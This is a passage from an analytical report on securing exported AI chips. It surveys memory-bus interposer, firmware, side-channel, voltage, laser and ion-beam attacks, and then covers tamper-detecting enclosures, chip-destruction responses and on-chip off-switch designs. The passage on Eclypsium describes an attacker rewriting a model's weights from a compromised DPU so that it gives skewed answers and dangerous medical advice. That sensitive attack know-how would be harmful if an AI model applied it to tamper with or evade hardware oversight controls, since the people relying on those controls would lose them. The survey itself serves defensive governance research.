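Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel confirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the method affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but kept its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Responding to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that when an attacker has physical access, its memory encryption gives limited secrecy and no protection against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

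This position matches what the companies designed. Intel had published the limits of its encryption in 2021, and Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, notes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. The RAND working paper observed that features like these were designed for a cloud provider with no reason to attack its own machines. For that customer, it was reasonable to give up some physical protection for speed and more encrypted memory.

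In an export sale, the exporter distrusts the party that holds the machines. Some blockchain projects have already used TEEs in this situation by letting anyone join who can present a valid attestation, wherever their machine is. The operators of these networks resemble the buyers of exported chips more closely than a cloud company does. One such network was BuilderNet, which assembles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest BuilderNet operator could see other people's transactions early and profit from them undetected.

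The usual remedies also help an exporter less. Since the disclosure, TEE users have begun checking that a machine is in a trusted cloud data centre, or accepting only listed processors known to be in secure places. Intel advises anyone who relies on its attestations to understand how well the platform is physically protected. An exporter can list the processors it sold, but it can't treat the buyer's building as evidence that they are secure.

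Repairs are limited too. Intel told the TEE.fail team that it cannot change the memory encryption with a microcode update, the usual way to fix a processor already in use. An integrity mode on Intel's newer Xeons adds protection against redirection attacks like Battering RAM, but TEE.fail's listening attack worked on the first generation with that mode.

AMD has sometimes fixed problems it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published on 11 August, concerned a physical attack that might let someone run their own code on the security processor inside AMD's server chips. AMD repeated that its threat model excluded physical access, but listed firmware updates it had released since November 2025. So "out of scope" means that the maker has not promised to address an attack, even if a fix is possible. An exporter that wants such a promise would need the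 chip's specification to cover physical attacks.

### Flaws in firmware and management processors

Attacks on firmware need little equipment and are the most natural source of class breaks. In October 2026 Eclypsium, a security firm, demonstrated a firmware attack on an Nvidia computing platform. Scripps News carried CNN's account under the title *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The attacker generally needs network access to one of two small computers in the server: the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators run the machine remotely, or the data processing unit (DPU), which takes over networking and security tasks. Certain security settings must also be off.

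From the DPU, the attacker can read and change the server's memory in under a minute, without the user noticing. The researchers altered a model's weights so that it gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, the tampered system told someone with chest pain to stay at home.

Nvidia told CNN that the work revealed nothing the industry did not already know, and that strong memory-access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effect depends on how operators configure and use them. Two independent experts CNN consulted found the work credible.

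An owner can change its own model's answers without Eclypsium's method, but the method matters to an exporter because it gives access to memory from below the operating system, where a monitoring program might not detect it. The settings it requires are an obstacle to an outside intruder, but not to an owner who can change them. An exporter would need protections that the buyer cannot switch off, or a chip that includes the state of those protections in its attestation.

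Other 2026 findings involved the start-up checks. In a conference talk, Eclypsium's Lyakhov showed how to bypass the signature check on Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU and used the bypass to install malicious software that loads before the DPU's operating system. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own attack team found 18 flaws in BMC firmware and built nine working exploits. AMD disclosed flaws in its EPYC server processors that an attacker with administrator rights could exploit. These flaws matter to an exporter because any owner has those rights. One, which AMD (2026) published in May, could let a local administrator run code in the security processor.

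A single flaw can also affect servers from many companies. According to a Russian-language news report, *Критическая 9,5-балльная уязвимость в UEFI ставит под удар большинство серверов планеты* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and Google found one in EDK II, the reference start-up code that nearly all server makers use. It lets an attacker on the local network run code before the usual start-up protections take effect, but only if the machine starts over the network and the attacker knows the firmware's memory layout. The researchers had planned to disclose the flaw in January 2027, but the firmware company AMI published a description and a fix early. Installing the fix on millions of machines will take months. A buyer who wanted to use the flaw could choose not to install the fix, unless the chip did not work with old firmware.

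Software can also cause physical errors. In August 2026, University of Toronto researchers disclosed GPUThor, a program that reads rows of a GPU's memory so intensively that bits in neighbouring rows change. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that GPUThor defeated the error correction Nvidia had recommended against such attacks and gave an ordinary user full control of the host computer. The owner of an exported chip would already have that control, and the attack affects four workstation cards, not data-centre chips. With error correction on, it also forced one card to reset every two hours, which would be easy to notice.

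#### A software unlock of a crippled Nvidia chip

The closest public parallel to defeating a governance limit is the unlocking of a cryptocurrency-mining card. Nvidia's CMP 170HX, launched in 2021, contains the same GA100 silicon as its A100 data-centre GPU, but Nvidia disabled most of the memory and much of the computing power. In June 2026, Jon Pry of Arizona State University published a paper showing how to defeat a protection in the GPU's security coprocessor. Others turned the method into CMP Unlocker, a free program that raises the usable memory of the 8-gigabyte card to 64 gigabytes without any physical work.

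Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reports that the price of second-hand cards rose from about $250 to more than $1,000 when word of the unlock spread. Buyers were willing to pay at least $750 more for a card whose limit they could remove, which is a rough market measure of what the class break was worth per card. Non-state attackers defeated this limit, but Nvidia had designed it to separate its products, not to resist a state.

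### Power and electromagnetic leakage

The current a chip draws varies slightly with the data it is handling, and the current produces a faint magnetic field. An attacker can record the current or the field while the chip uses a secret key many times, then test guesses about the key against the recordings. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try, but the recordings can allow the attacker to test each of its 16 bytes separately, which leaves only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

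An AI chip at full load draws hundreds of watts, which would tend to drown out the signal from a small security circuit. But the owner can take recordings when most of the chip is idle, such as during start-up. Designers can mix random numbers into the calculation to obscure the signal, or replace a key after a limited number of uses so that nobody can collect enough recordings.

Some attacks need no external probe, because processors contain power-management circuits that software can read or disturb. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024) surveys such attacks on TEEs. It points out that with a TEE, trusted and untrusted programs share one processor, whereas older designs put the secrets in a separate security chip. A separate chip makes it harder for hostile software to observe or disturb the secret calculation, but the owner can still attach a probe to that chip.

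### Voltage and laser faults

Voltage attacks work because a brief disturbance in the power supply can make a chip skip an instruction or misread a value. In November 2026 a researcher known as Kate reported using such a fault on the CMP 170HX, going well beyond the software unlock. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* explains that disturbing the supply as the chip started let her write to locked fuses that record which parts of the chip are enabled.

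The central component of Kate's equipment was an $8 microcontroller, according to Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*. She said OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had designed the circuit board, so a language model supplied some of the skill. Nine of ten cards ended up with the full 80 gigabytes of memory and one with 64. In a single benchmark, an unlocked card was about 20% faster than an A100, because Nvidia disables more of the chip's computing units on the A100 than Kate left disabled on her cards.

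She reported that each card took between one and 48 hours of work. At the $50 an hour assumed in the earlier laboratory example, labour would cost $50 to $2,400 per card. The unlocked card still cannot fully replace an A100, which sells for about $20,000. Its NVLink connection, which joins GPUs into larger systems, does not fully work, and she had not tested its error correction. These are one person's self-published results. She said she had told Nvidia before publishing, and Nvidia has not commented publicly.

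Kate attributes the flaw to a design decision that other chip makers can avoid. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so in a safe design, blowing more fuses can only remove abilities. On the GA100, it can also restore them. Nvidia cannot correct this in cards it has already sold. The result shows that a physical attack on an Nvidia data-centre die can be cheap enough to repeat on many cards. The GA100 dates from 2020, however, and the result does not establish that the newer Hopper or Blackwell chips share the flaw.

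A laser can cause the same kind of error in a much smaller area. One researcher used a laser on the RP2350, a cheap Raspberry Pi microcontroller, specifically to avoid the chip's detectors for supply glitches. He ground away part of the package and fired a short pulse into the back of the die. Defenders therefore need sensors near critical circuits as well as any on the power supply. Laser attacks require more specialised equipment, and the attacker must expose the silicon of every chip without ruining it.

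### Optical probing through the back of the die

Silicon is transparent to some infrared light. When an instrument shines this light through the back of a working chip, the reflection changes slightly with the transistors' voltage, so an observer can read signals without touching a wire. Chip makers use such instruments to find out why a chip failed.

In 2026, AMD published two bulletins about researchers who had used the technique on its 7-Series FPGAs, chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure by loading a file. Customers encrypt this file to keep their designs secret, but the chip has to decrypt it before use. In *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (10 February 2026), AMD acknowledged that an attacker could recover the decrypted data. *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2 September 2026) described another attack, in which Antonio Saavedra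 read the decrypted file as it crossed an internal port on an Artix-7. AMD believed that related devices were exposed in principle.

Both times, AMD said the attack was outside its threat model. The September bulletin said the attack requires specialised failure-analysis equipment and unrestricted access to the back of the die, but did not say how much it would cost or how long it would take. For customers at higher risk, AMD suggested tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, and coatings that make the silicon harder to reach. This advice implies that the chip cannot resist the attack without external protection.

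AI chips may be harder to read this way. The 7-Series dates from the early 2010s, and its transistors are much larger than those of a current AI chip. On an AI chip, a spot of infrared light would cover many transistors at once and blend their signals. But large processors usually sit face down in their packages, so an attacker can reach the back of the die by removing the cooler. The chip would then have to keep running without its normal cooler. Neither bulletin shows whether someone could read a key from an AI chip under those conditions.

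### Circuit editing with a focused ion beam

Chip makers use a focused ion beam, a stream of charged atoms, to test a correction to a chip's wiring before paying for new masks. An attacker could use it to disconnect an alarm or to make a licence check always pass.

Another published attack on the RP2350 used an ion beam to help read data from the chip's antifuse memory, write-once storage that can hold a device key. The attackers did not alter the circuit. Editing an AI chip's circuit and then using the chip is harder, because the edit must not damage anything else and the die has far more layers of wiring than a microcontroller. None of the AI-chip results described here involved such an edit.

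The machines are expensive, but some universities rent them out with an operator for the low hundreds of dollars an hour, so a company could afford a trial on one chip. Editing thousands of chips would require dedicated machines and, more importantly, a low failure rate. Designs such as the embedded off-switch, with its thousands of separate checks, are therefore meant to require many more edits on each chip.

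### The attack classes compared

A dash in this table means that the works discussed above give no figure, though one may exist elsewhere. The entries on skill and class breaks are judgements based on the experiments.

| Attack class | Equipment cost | Skill | Time per device | Class break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory interposer | Under €50 (Battering RAM) to just under $1,000 (TEE.fail) | Hobbyist electronics, expert software | About 45 minutes for WireTap's key extraction | Only if devices share a key, or the checker accepts one stolen key for many machines |
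| Firmware and management processors | — (mostly a computer and network access) | Expert to find a flaw, modest to reuse it | Under a minute (Eclypsium) | Yes, until the maker repairs it and owners install the repair |
| Power and electromagnetic leakage | — | Specialist | — | Only if devices share a key |
| Voltage faults | $8 for the main component (GA100), plus a board and tools | Skilled soldering and chip knowledge | 1 to 48 hours (GA100) | No, the work repeats on each card |
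| Laser faults | — | Specialist | — | No, unless the fault reveals a shared secret |
| Optical probing | — (failure-analysis equipment) | Specialist | — | No, unless it reveals a shared secret |
| Focused ion beam | Low hundreds of dollars an hour to hire | Specialist | — | No, each chip needs its own edits |

The missing figures are mostly in the lower rows, where an exporter worried about attacks by states most needs them. Cheap attacks are better documented, partly because more people can afford to try them.

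### What these results leave open about state laboratories

A published attack gives an upper limit on the cost of one success, because a team has already done it with the equipment described. It doesn't show how much less a better-prepared team would spend. The $170,000 estimate for memory eavesdropping misled people who treated it as a barrier, because it assumed suitable modern instruments and TEE.fail used old ones. Estimates for laser and ion-beam work could also be too high.

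University researchers also choose targets they can afford to break, such as second-hand mining cards or old FPGAs. A current AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and an attacker might ruin dozens while learning. A state could absorb that loss, and it might have stolen circuit layouts to work from. The lack of a published attack on a current chip's fuses or security processor is therefore weak evidence that they are secure. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts, so it may be unclear whether anyone has even tried.

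Academic work can also exaggerate the danger. Researchers need only one convincing success for a paper, and they can choose a favourable unit, discard damaged ones and spend months on preparation. A state that wants 10,000 working chips needs a process that succeeds nearly every time, and the chips must then run reliably for years under heavy load. Kate's ten cards are the largest run among the physical attacks described here, but they are weak evidence of how the next thousand would turn out. Ken Ashe, an analyst quoted by TechRadar, similarly distinguishes one successful hack from ten repeatable cards, which he would call infrastructure.

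The dispute over whether states could attack chips at scale depended on whether each chip would take about 40 hours or 400. The GA100 result is within the lower figure for some cards and slightly above it for others, but it concerns an old design with a flaw that was unusually helpful to the attacker. The experiments described here don't show how many hours ion-beam edits would take on a current AI chip, or what share of chips would survive them.

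## Enclosures that detect tampering

AMD suggested tamper-responsive enclosures against optical probing, but they would also hinder most other physical attacks, because an attacker must first reach a memory slot, a power line or the back of the die. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue for protecting the device from outside because chips are so slow and expensive to develop that makers include defences in the silicon to varying degrees, and not in every chip of a device.

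A sealed box that only shows marks of tampering may be enough inside an organisation's own buildings. Schanfein, Denslow and Larimer (2018), in *Active Tamper Detection for Secure Enclosures*, argue that such a box works less well for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which leaves its equipment unattended. An exporter is in a similar position, so most proposals for AI chips add sensors to the enclosure.

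### From a cut wire to an erased key

A common design lines the enclosure with a mesh of thin conductive tracks, folded back and forth to cover the whole surface. Before the device leaves the factory, a small monitoring circuit inside measures the resistance of the tracks and stores it as a baseline. The circuit then keeps measuring the resistance and compares each value with the baseline. The values never match exactly, because resistance changes with temperature and the circuit adds noise, so the designer sets a threshold that normal variation should not cross.

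A drill that cuts a track sends the resistance far past the threshold. The monitoring circuit then responds, usually by erasing the secret keys, which it holds in memory that needs constant power. A battery keeps the circuit and the memory running when the server is unplugged. Without the battery, an attacker could switch off the server, open the enclosure and repair the mesh before switching the server on again.

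*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier et al., 2019) describes two commercial meshes. The mesh in IBM's 4765, a certified cryptographic card, has four layers of tracks with no visible gaps, under an opaque resin that is hard to remove with tools or solvents. The layout differs from card to card, so an attacker would have to map each one afresh. HP's Atalla module had coarser tracks, 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart, which formed a single loop and left no room to vary the layout. An attacker who had mapped one HP cover would know roughly where the tracks ran in all of them.

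The width of the tracks determines the smallest hole the mesh is certain to detect. If tracks and gaps both have width w, a drill is certain to sever a track only if its diameter is at least 3w. A narrower drill could remove part of one track, cross the gap and stop partway through the next. If a second layer of tracks covers the gaps, 2w is enough. Payment-industry test rules that Immler and colleagues quote specify tracks about 0.15 mm wide, which gives a minimum of 0.3 mm with two layers. For a single layer of HP's tracks, the minimum is 3 mm.

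The battery is the main practical drawback. Monitoring has to start at the factory and continue in transit, when heat and vibration can exceed normal levels and set off a false alarm. Suppliers therefore send such devices by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. If the battery runs out, the device loses its keys and nobody can confirm that it is intact. An export delay could outlast the battery. If the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong had been in such enclosures, each would have needed a working battery throughout the wait.

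### Covers that contain the key

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or structure whose random manufacturing variations yield a key. Most PUFs are inside a chip, where they cannot detect an attack on the rest of the board. Immler and colleagues instead made a PUF out of the cover, a 14 cm square produced with the standard process for flexible circuit boards.

The cover contains a fine mesh of electrodes. The capacitance between neighbouring electrodes, which is their capacity to store electric charge, varies slightly from one cover to the next. At the factory, a circuit under the cover measures these capacitances, derives a key from them and discards the key, keeping only some data to correct later measurement errors. Each time the device starts, the circuit checks for cut or touching electrodes, repeats the measurement and reconstructs the key, which decrypts the device's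 secrets. A hole in the cover changes the capacitances, so the circuit can no longer reconstruct the key.

This arrangement needs no battery, because the device holds the key in memory only while it is running. During that time, the circuit continues to monitor the mesh and erases the key if it detects damage.

Temperature also changes the capacitances, and the error correction must allow for that. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that the more variation the correction tolerates, the more damage an attacker can do without losing the key.

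Immler and colleagues evaluated 115 covers, carried out sample physical attacks and environmental tests, and concluded that the results supported their design. They aimed for protection comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the second-highest level in a US government standard. They assumed that an attacker could not make holes narrower than 0.3 mm, and they left out removal of the cover, which they considered impractical. They estimated that opening a chip underneath would take a hole of 3 to 6 mm or several small ones, so a single 0.3 mm hole would be of little use for that. The designers ran these tests themselves, and none involved an AI chip.

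Petrie and Aarne list two weaknesses that matter more in an AI server. Deriving the key might take seconds, while active sensors can respond in closer to milliseconds, so a PUF alone may react too slowly. The key also passes through wires and registers as the circuit reconstructs it, where a microscopic probe or a laser could read it. One remedy is to arrange the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.

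### Sensing with radio waves

Wrapping a mesh around a whole server is difficult and expensive. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, instead put two antennas inside a metal case. One antenna transmits, and the other receives the signal both directly and after it reflects off the components and walls. A foreign object changes the reflections, so the monitoring circuit can detect it by comparing the received signal with a baseline, as it would with a mesh.

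The researchers tested the idea by having a robot lower needles through holes drilled in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system detected needles 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm inside. Detection was harder in a working Dell server, because its components blocked the signal in places and its fans and changing temperature disturbed it. The robot could reach 170 positions, and the researchers limited their main test to 117 that the antennas covered well. For ten days, they repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm while the processors alternated between idling and full load.

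With a laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108. Neither set-up gave any false alarms, because the researchers set the threshold just high enough to exclude every reading of the untouched server. The rates therefore show how well readings with the needle can be separated from readings without it, but not how often a new server would raise a false alarm.

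The radio is also least sensitive close to the walls, so the underside of the main board would probably be exposed. A plastic needle carrying a very thin wire might disturb the signal less than a metal one. However, the robot used existing holes, and Staat and colleagues expect that drilling into a running server would itself disturb the signal.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up experiment meant to make the method less sensitive to fans. The original system used 7 GHz of radio spectrum, which could conflict with rules on who may transmit at which frequencies. The new system used only 20 MHz and added a programmable reflector, a circuit board with 64 elements that each reflect the signal in one of two ways. The researchers inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm into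 a desktop computer at 250 positions. The results with random reflector settings are averages.

| Fan and reflector | Threshold | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan off, random settings | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, random settings | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, random settings | Raised to allow for the fan | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, tuned settings | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
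| Fan on, tuned settings | Raised to allow for the fan | 0% | 23% |

Tuning the reflector removed most of the fan's effect, but a false-alarm rate of 2.4% per reading is still far too high for an automatic response. If the errors were independent, taking one reading a second would set off a false alarm about every 42 seconds. The designer could require several suspicious readings in a row, but this would give an attacker more time.

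Shaygan Tabar and colleagues also considered an attacker who builds a copy of the computer, measures how a needle changes the signal, and transmits a second signal to cancel that change. Secretly varying the reflector's settings makes the right cancelling signal hard to predict. In their simulation, the attacker escaped detection less than 10% of the time at the best frequencies. The enclosure then has to protect the reflector's settings along with its other secrets.

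### Heat, cables and repairs

A manufacturer can wrap a payment module in plastic and resin because the module produces little heat and exchanges little data. An AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. According to Petrie and Aarne, a tamper-detecting barrier can surround both the chip and its cooler, or it can go between them, in which case it must be very thin and conduct heat very well.

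An ordinary mesh would not work between the chip and its cooler because it would let too little heat through. The temperature difference across a layer equals the power multiplied by the layer's thickness, divided by its conductivity and its area. Suppose the mesh is a film 0.1 mm thick with a contact area of 25 square centimetres, and it conducts 0.2 watts per metre per degree, as common plastics do. At 1,200 watts, the side facing the chip would be 240°C hotter than the side facing the cooler. A material that conducted 25 times better would reduce the difference to about 10°C.

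If the barrier also surrounds the cooler, heat has to get out through it. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inwards, with a radio sensor monitoring the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the barrier, or a closed loop inside could transfer heat to a second loop outside. One design may not suit all servers. *Secure AI*, a product page from the server maker Supermicro, lists an eight-GPU Blackwell machine in an air-cooled version and a liquid-cooled version half as tall. Liquid cooling should help radio sensing because it needs fewer fans, but neither radio experiment included coolant pipes.

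Cables are another difficulty, because anyone who can reach one outside the enclosure can read or alter the data it carries. The chips would have to encrypt that data, and Supermicro's machine connects its GPUs at 1.8 terabytes a second. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's 900 gigabytes a second of NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11%. Dedicated circuits could reduce this. Traffic that stays inside the enclosure needs less protection, which is a reason to make the enclosure larger.

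A smaller enclosure would need to be opened for repairs less often. If a technician can open an enclosure and close it again, an attacker may be able to as well, so it would be safer never to reopen it. If 5% of chips need physical attention each year, an enclosure with eight chips has a 34% chance of needing to be opened within a year, and one holding a 72-chip rack has a 97.5% chance. The rack would average 3.6 failures a year, or about 14 over four years.

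The operator could buy spares in advance and leave failed chips in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, where every chip connects through central switches, than in Google's systems, where the chips form a grid and a failed chip makes it harder to route data. At the assumed failure rate, the spares would add about a fifth to the cost of the rack's chips. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would ordinarily accept a 1 to 2% increase in total cost, or about 5% if regulation required it.

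### Enclosing a chip, a tray, a rack or a building

An enclosure around a single chip can go on early in the supply chain, before anyone can divert the chip. An attacker would also probably need advanced tools, such as a focused ion beam, to alter circuits inside it. But this kind of enclosure requires close cooperation from the chip maker and has to handle all the chip's heat at its source. Sensors and shields inside the chip's package are a related approach.

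A tray or rack enclosure is quicker to develop, because it can follow the standard dimensions of server equipment and needs less knowledge of the chip inside. Petrie and Aarne also mention treating an entire data centre as the enclosure. Seals and round-the-clock cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, could protect it without changes to the chips. Most data centres already have cameras, but technicians enter every day, so the monitoring would have to distinguish legitimate work from tampering.

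An attacker who defeats a larger enclosure gets more chips at once. Suppose opening any enclosure undetected costs $100,000. For a single chip, that exceeds the $30,000 gain assumed in the earlier break-even examples, so the attack loses money. The cost per chip falls to $12,500 for a tray of eight and about $1,400 for a rack of 72. Defeating a rack enclosure would therefore have to cost more than $2 million to deter an attacker as much as a single-chip enclosure that costs $30,000 to defeat. A larger enclosure also has more surface where flaws can occur.

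A tray or rack enclosure can be combined with a chip enclosure. The outer enclosure makes it harder to bring tools near the chip, and the inner one limits what an attacker gains by getting through the outer one.

### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

The simplest response to an alarm is to erase the keys that sign the device's reports. The exporter then stops receiving valid reports and knows that something has happened, but the chip can still compute unless it needs those keys to run. If the factory wrote the signing key into one-time fuses, an enclosure added later can't erase it and can erase only the keys in its own circuits.

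A designer could encrypt something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware, with a key that the alarm erases. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker, who could get every disabled chip running again with a single working copy of the firmware, leaked, for example, by a dishonest employee at the manufacturer. They therefore consider ways to damage the chip permanently if the buyer is openly hostile.

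One option is a set of large capacitors that charge during normal operation and, when an alarm goes off, release a surge that destroys critical circuits. Another is to use antifuses, tiny links that start disconnected and join permanently under high voltage. A maker could scatter thousands or millions of them across the chip and design it to work only if they are in the right state. A third, more experimental option is to coat the chip's surface with nanothermite, a reactive material that burns intensely when ignited.

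| Response | Effect on keys | Can the chip compute afterwards? | Can it be added to existing hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing signing keys | Removes them | Yes, unless it needs them to run | Yes, for keys in the added circuits |
| Erasing the key to encrypted firmware | Removes that key | Not until the attacker obtains working firmware | Probably only with the chip maker's help |
| Surge from capacitors | May leave a fused key intact | No, if the surge works as intended | Yes |
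| Antifuses | Depends on the design | No | No, the maker must design them in |
| Reactive material | Uncertain, depends on the damage | No, if it destroys the right parts | Not yet shown for nanothermite |

If a surge destroys a chip's computing circuits but leaves its fuses intact, a laboratory might still read the key from the fuses and use it to fake the chip's location. To prevent both forgery and further use of the chip, a design would therefore need to erase the key and destroy the chip.

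The most direct experiments on destroying a GPU come from a BSides Las Vegas conference talk, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025). The speaker argued that physical destruction gives a stronger guarantee than erasing keys, and that commercial explosive components were cheaper and better proven than nanothermite. Licensed specialists handled the explosives in eight trials of different arrangements. Four trials destroyed the chip, one only knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had unclear results. The talk called the method suitable for immediate deployment, but also said a practical version would need permits, transport approval and a certified container to protect people nearby. Until those requirements are met, the method is not ready for a data centre where technicians work daily.

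Another concern about an automatic response is that someone could trigger it deliberately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the detection and response circuits separate from the processor that communicates with the outside, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. That should reassure a buyer who worries about a hidden off-switch, but it also means that the exporter cannot cancel a mistaken response.

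### What false alarms would cost

Suppose a facility has 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each to replace, or $300 million in total, and an alarm that only erases keys costs $600 for a technician's visit and two days of lost use. These figures and the alarm rates in the table are assumptions.

| False alarms per chip per year | Alarms per year | Annual cost if each destroys a chip | Annual cost if each erases keys |
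|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $3 million | $60,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | $300,000 | $6,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | $30,000 | $600 |

A false alarm is 50 times as expensive if it destroys the chip. To keep losses from false alarms below 1% of the chips' value over four years, a system that destroys chips could have at most one false alarm per 400 chips a year. At one reading a second, that allows one error in about 13 billion readings. The first radio experiment's ten days without an alarm on one server are too little data to establish such a low rate. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, the result would have been statistically compatible with more than 100 false alarms a year.

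Enclosure size does not change the average loss if each enclosure has the same alarm rate, because rack alarms are rarer across the facility but each one destroys 72 chips. In practice, a rack has more fans, cables and surface to monitor, so its alarm rate would probably be higher.

The table also treats alarms as independent. A cooling failure, a power surge or an earthquake could set off many alarms at once. IBM's card is specified to operate only between 10 and 35°C, and some modules erase their keys if the temperature leaves a set range. If all 10,000 chips were in one hall that overheated, and every enclosure destroyed its chip, the loss would be $300 million.

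False alarms can also hide real attacks. If there are 100 false alarms in an average year, the total would often vary by ten in either direction by chance. A buyer could use ten chips to practise an attack and report them as false alarms without the total looking unusual. To detect this, the exporter would need to examine the chips, which is possible if the tamper response has erased their keys but much harder if it has pulverised them.

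A graded response could make mistakes less damaging. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* describes a prototype, intended for military devices, that learned to distinguish two kinds of normal surroundings from four kinds of physical attack. It responds in layers and can recover after an alarm, which its designers say reduces false alarms. In an AI server, weak evidence of intrusion might suspend the chip's signing key until someone inspected it, while a severed mesh would trigger permanent damage. The designer would have to ensure that an attacker could not keep every signal below the threshold for the stronger response.

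### Enclosures built for AI hardware

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne still listed a tamper-evident enclosure as a project for future research, in a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. They described an existing flexHEG prototype that measures power consumption to identify a chip's workload, which is the monitoring half of the design. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the whole system was technically feasible, but expected early versions might have to compromise on security.

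TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, makes the stronger claim that its product prevents nanometre-scale alterations to AI chips, and so stops an attacker from stealing model weights or disabling governance features. Its design work has included sensor layers and conductive traces, the same basic elements as older meshes. These are the company's own descriptions of its product, and an exporter would need to know what share of attacks it detects, how often it raises false alarms and how well it handles the heat of a chip at full load.

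Two private funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation, supported the GPU destruction trials. The trials used Nvidia's P100, a much older data-centre GPU, and tested only the response, with no tamper sensor to trigger it. The radio experiments tested sensing without a response, in an ordinary server and a desktop computer, with the measuring instruments outside the case. A deployed system would need those instruments inside, where the enclosure could protect them.

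None of this work is an independent test of a complete enclosure around a working AI server. The closest commercial products are certified modules from IBM and Private Machines, which protect much smaller or less demanding hardware. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the current modules, though researchers broke an older IBM one. They still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, and they could not estimate the cost of doing so for each additional device.

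## Protection built into the chip and its package

An attacker who gets through an enclosure finds an ordinary chip inside. The governance feature can instead be built into the circuits that do the chip's work, so that removing it damages the chip. James Petrie, who co-wrote the flexHEG reports, sets out such a design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Ansari calls it the most detailed proposal of its kind, but lists hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research. Ansari also cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

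### How a security block works

Each of the design's thousands of security blocks works like the dead man's handle on a train, letting work continue only while someone keeps approving it. Every block goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it will use only once, from electrical noise in a ring of logic gates.
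2. A controller elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser, the body that decides who may use the chip.
3. The authoriser signs each nonce with a private key. The result is a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against the authoriser's public key, which is part of the printed circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
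5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it permits. At zero, it stops doing its part of the chip's work until it receives another licence.

A block's part of the work can be as simple as routing data packets, sending each one left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. If one such switch stops working, the data no longer arrives and the calculation fails. The designer can place the switch's transistors right beside those that check the licence, so that an attempt to edit either risks damaging the other.

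The nonce prevents a buyer from reusing an old licence. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences a day for five years, they would use about 3.65 × 10¹³ nonces out of 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible ones. The chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵. This assumes the nonces are random. An attacker who could disturb the generator might make it repeat nonces, so the design allows for several sources of noise in each block.

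As in RAND's offline licensing design, the chip stores only a public key, so an attacker who read its circuits still could not forge a licence. The controller that carries the messages needs little protection, because altering a licence makes it invalid.

### Whether the blocks are too small

The area estimate starts from a published circuit that handles this type of signature with just under 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which the design rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, so:

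10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

The estimate assumes that a given share of the transistors takes up the same share of the chip's area. It leaves out the wiring that connects the blocks to the controller, and the paper acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

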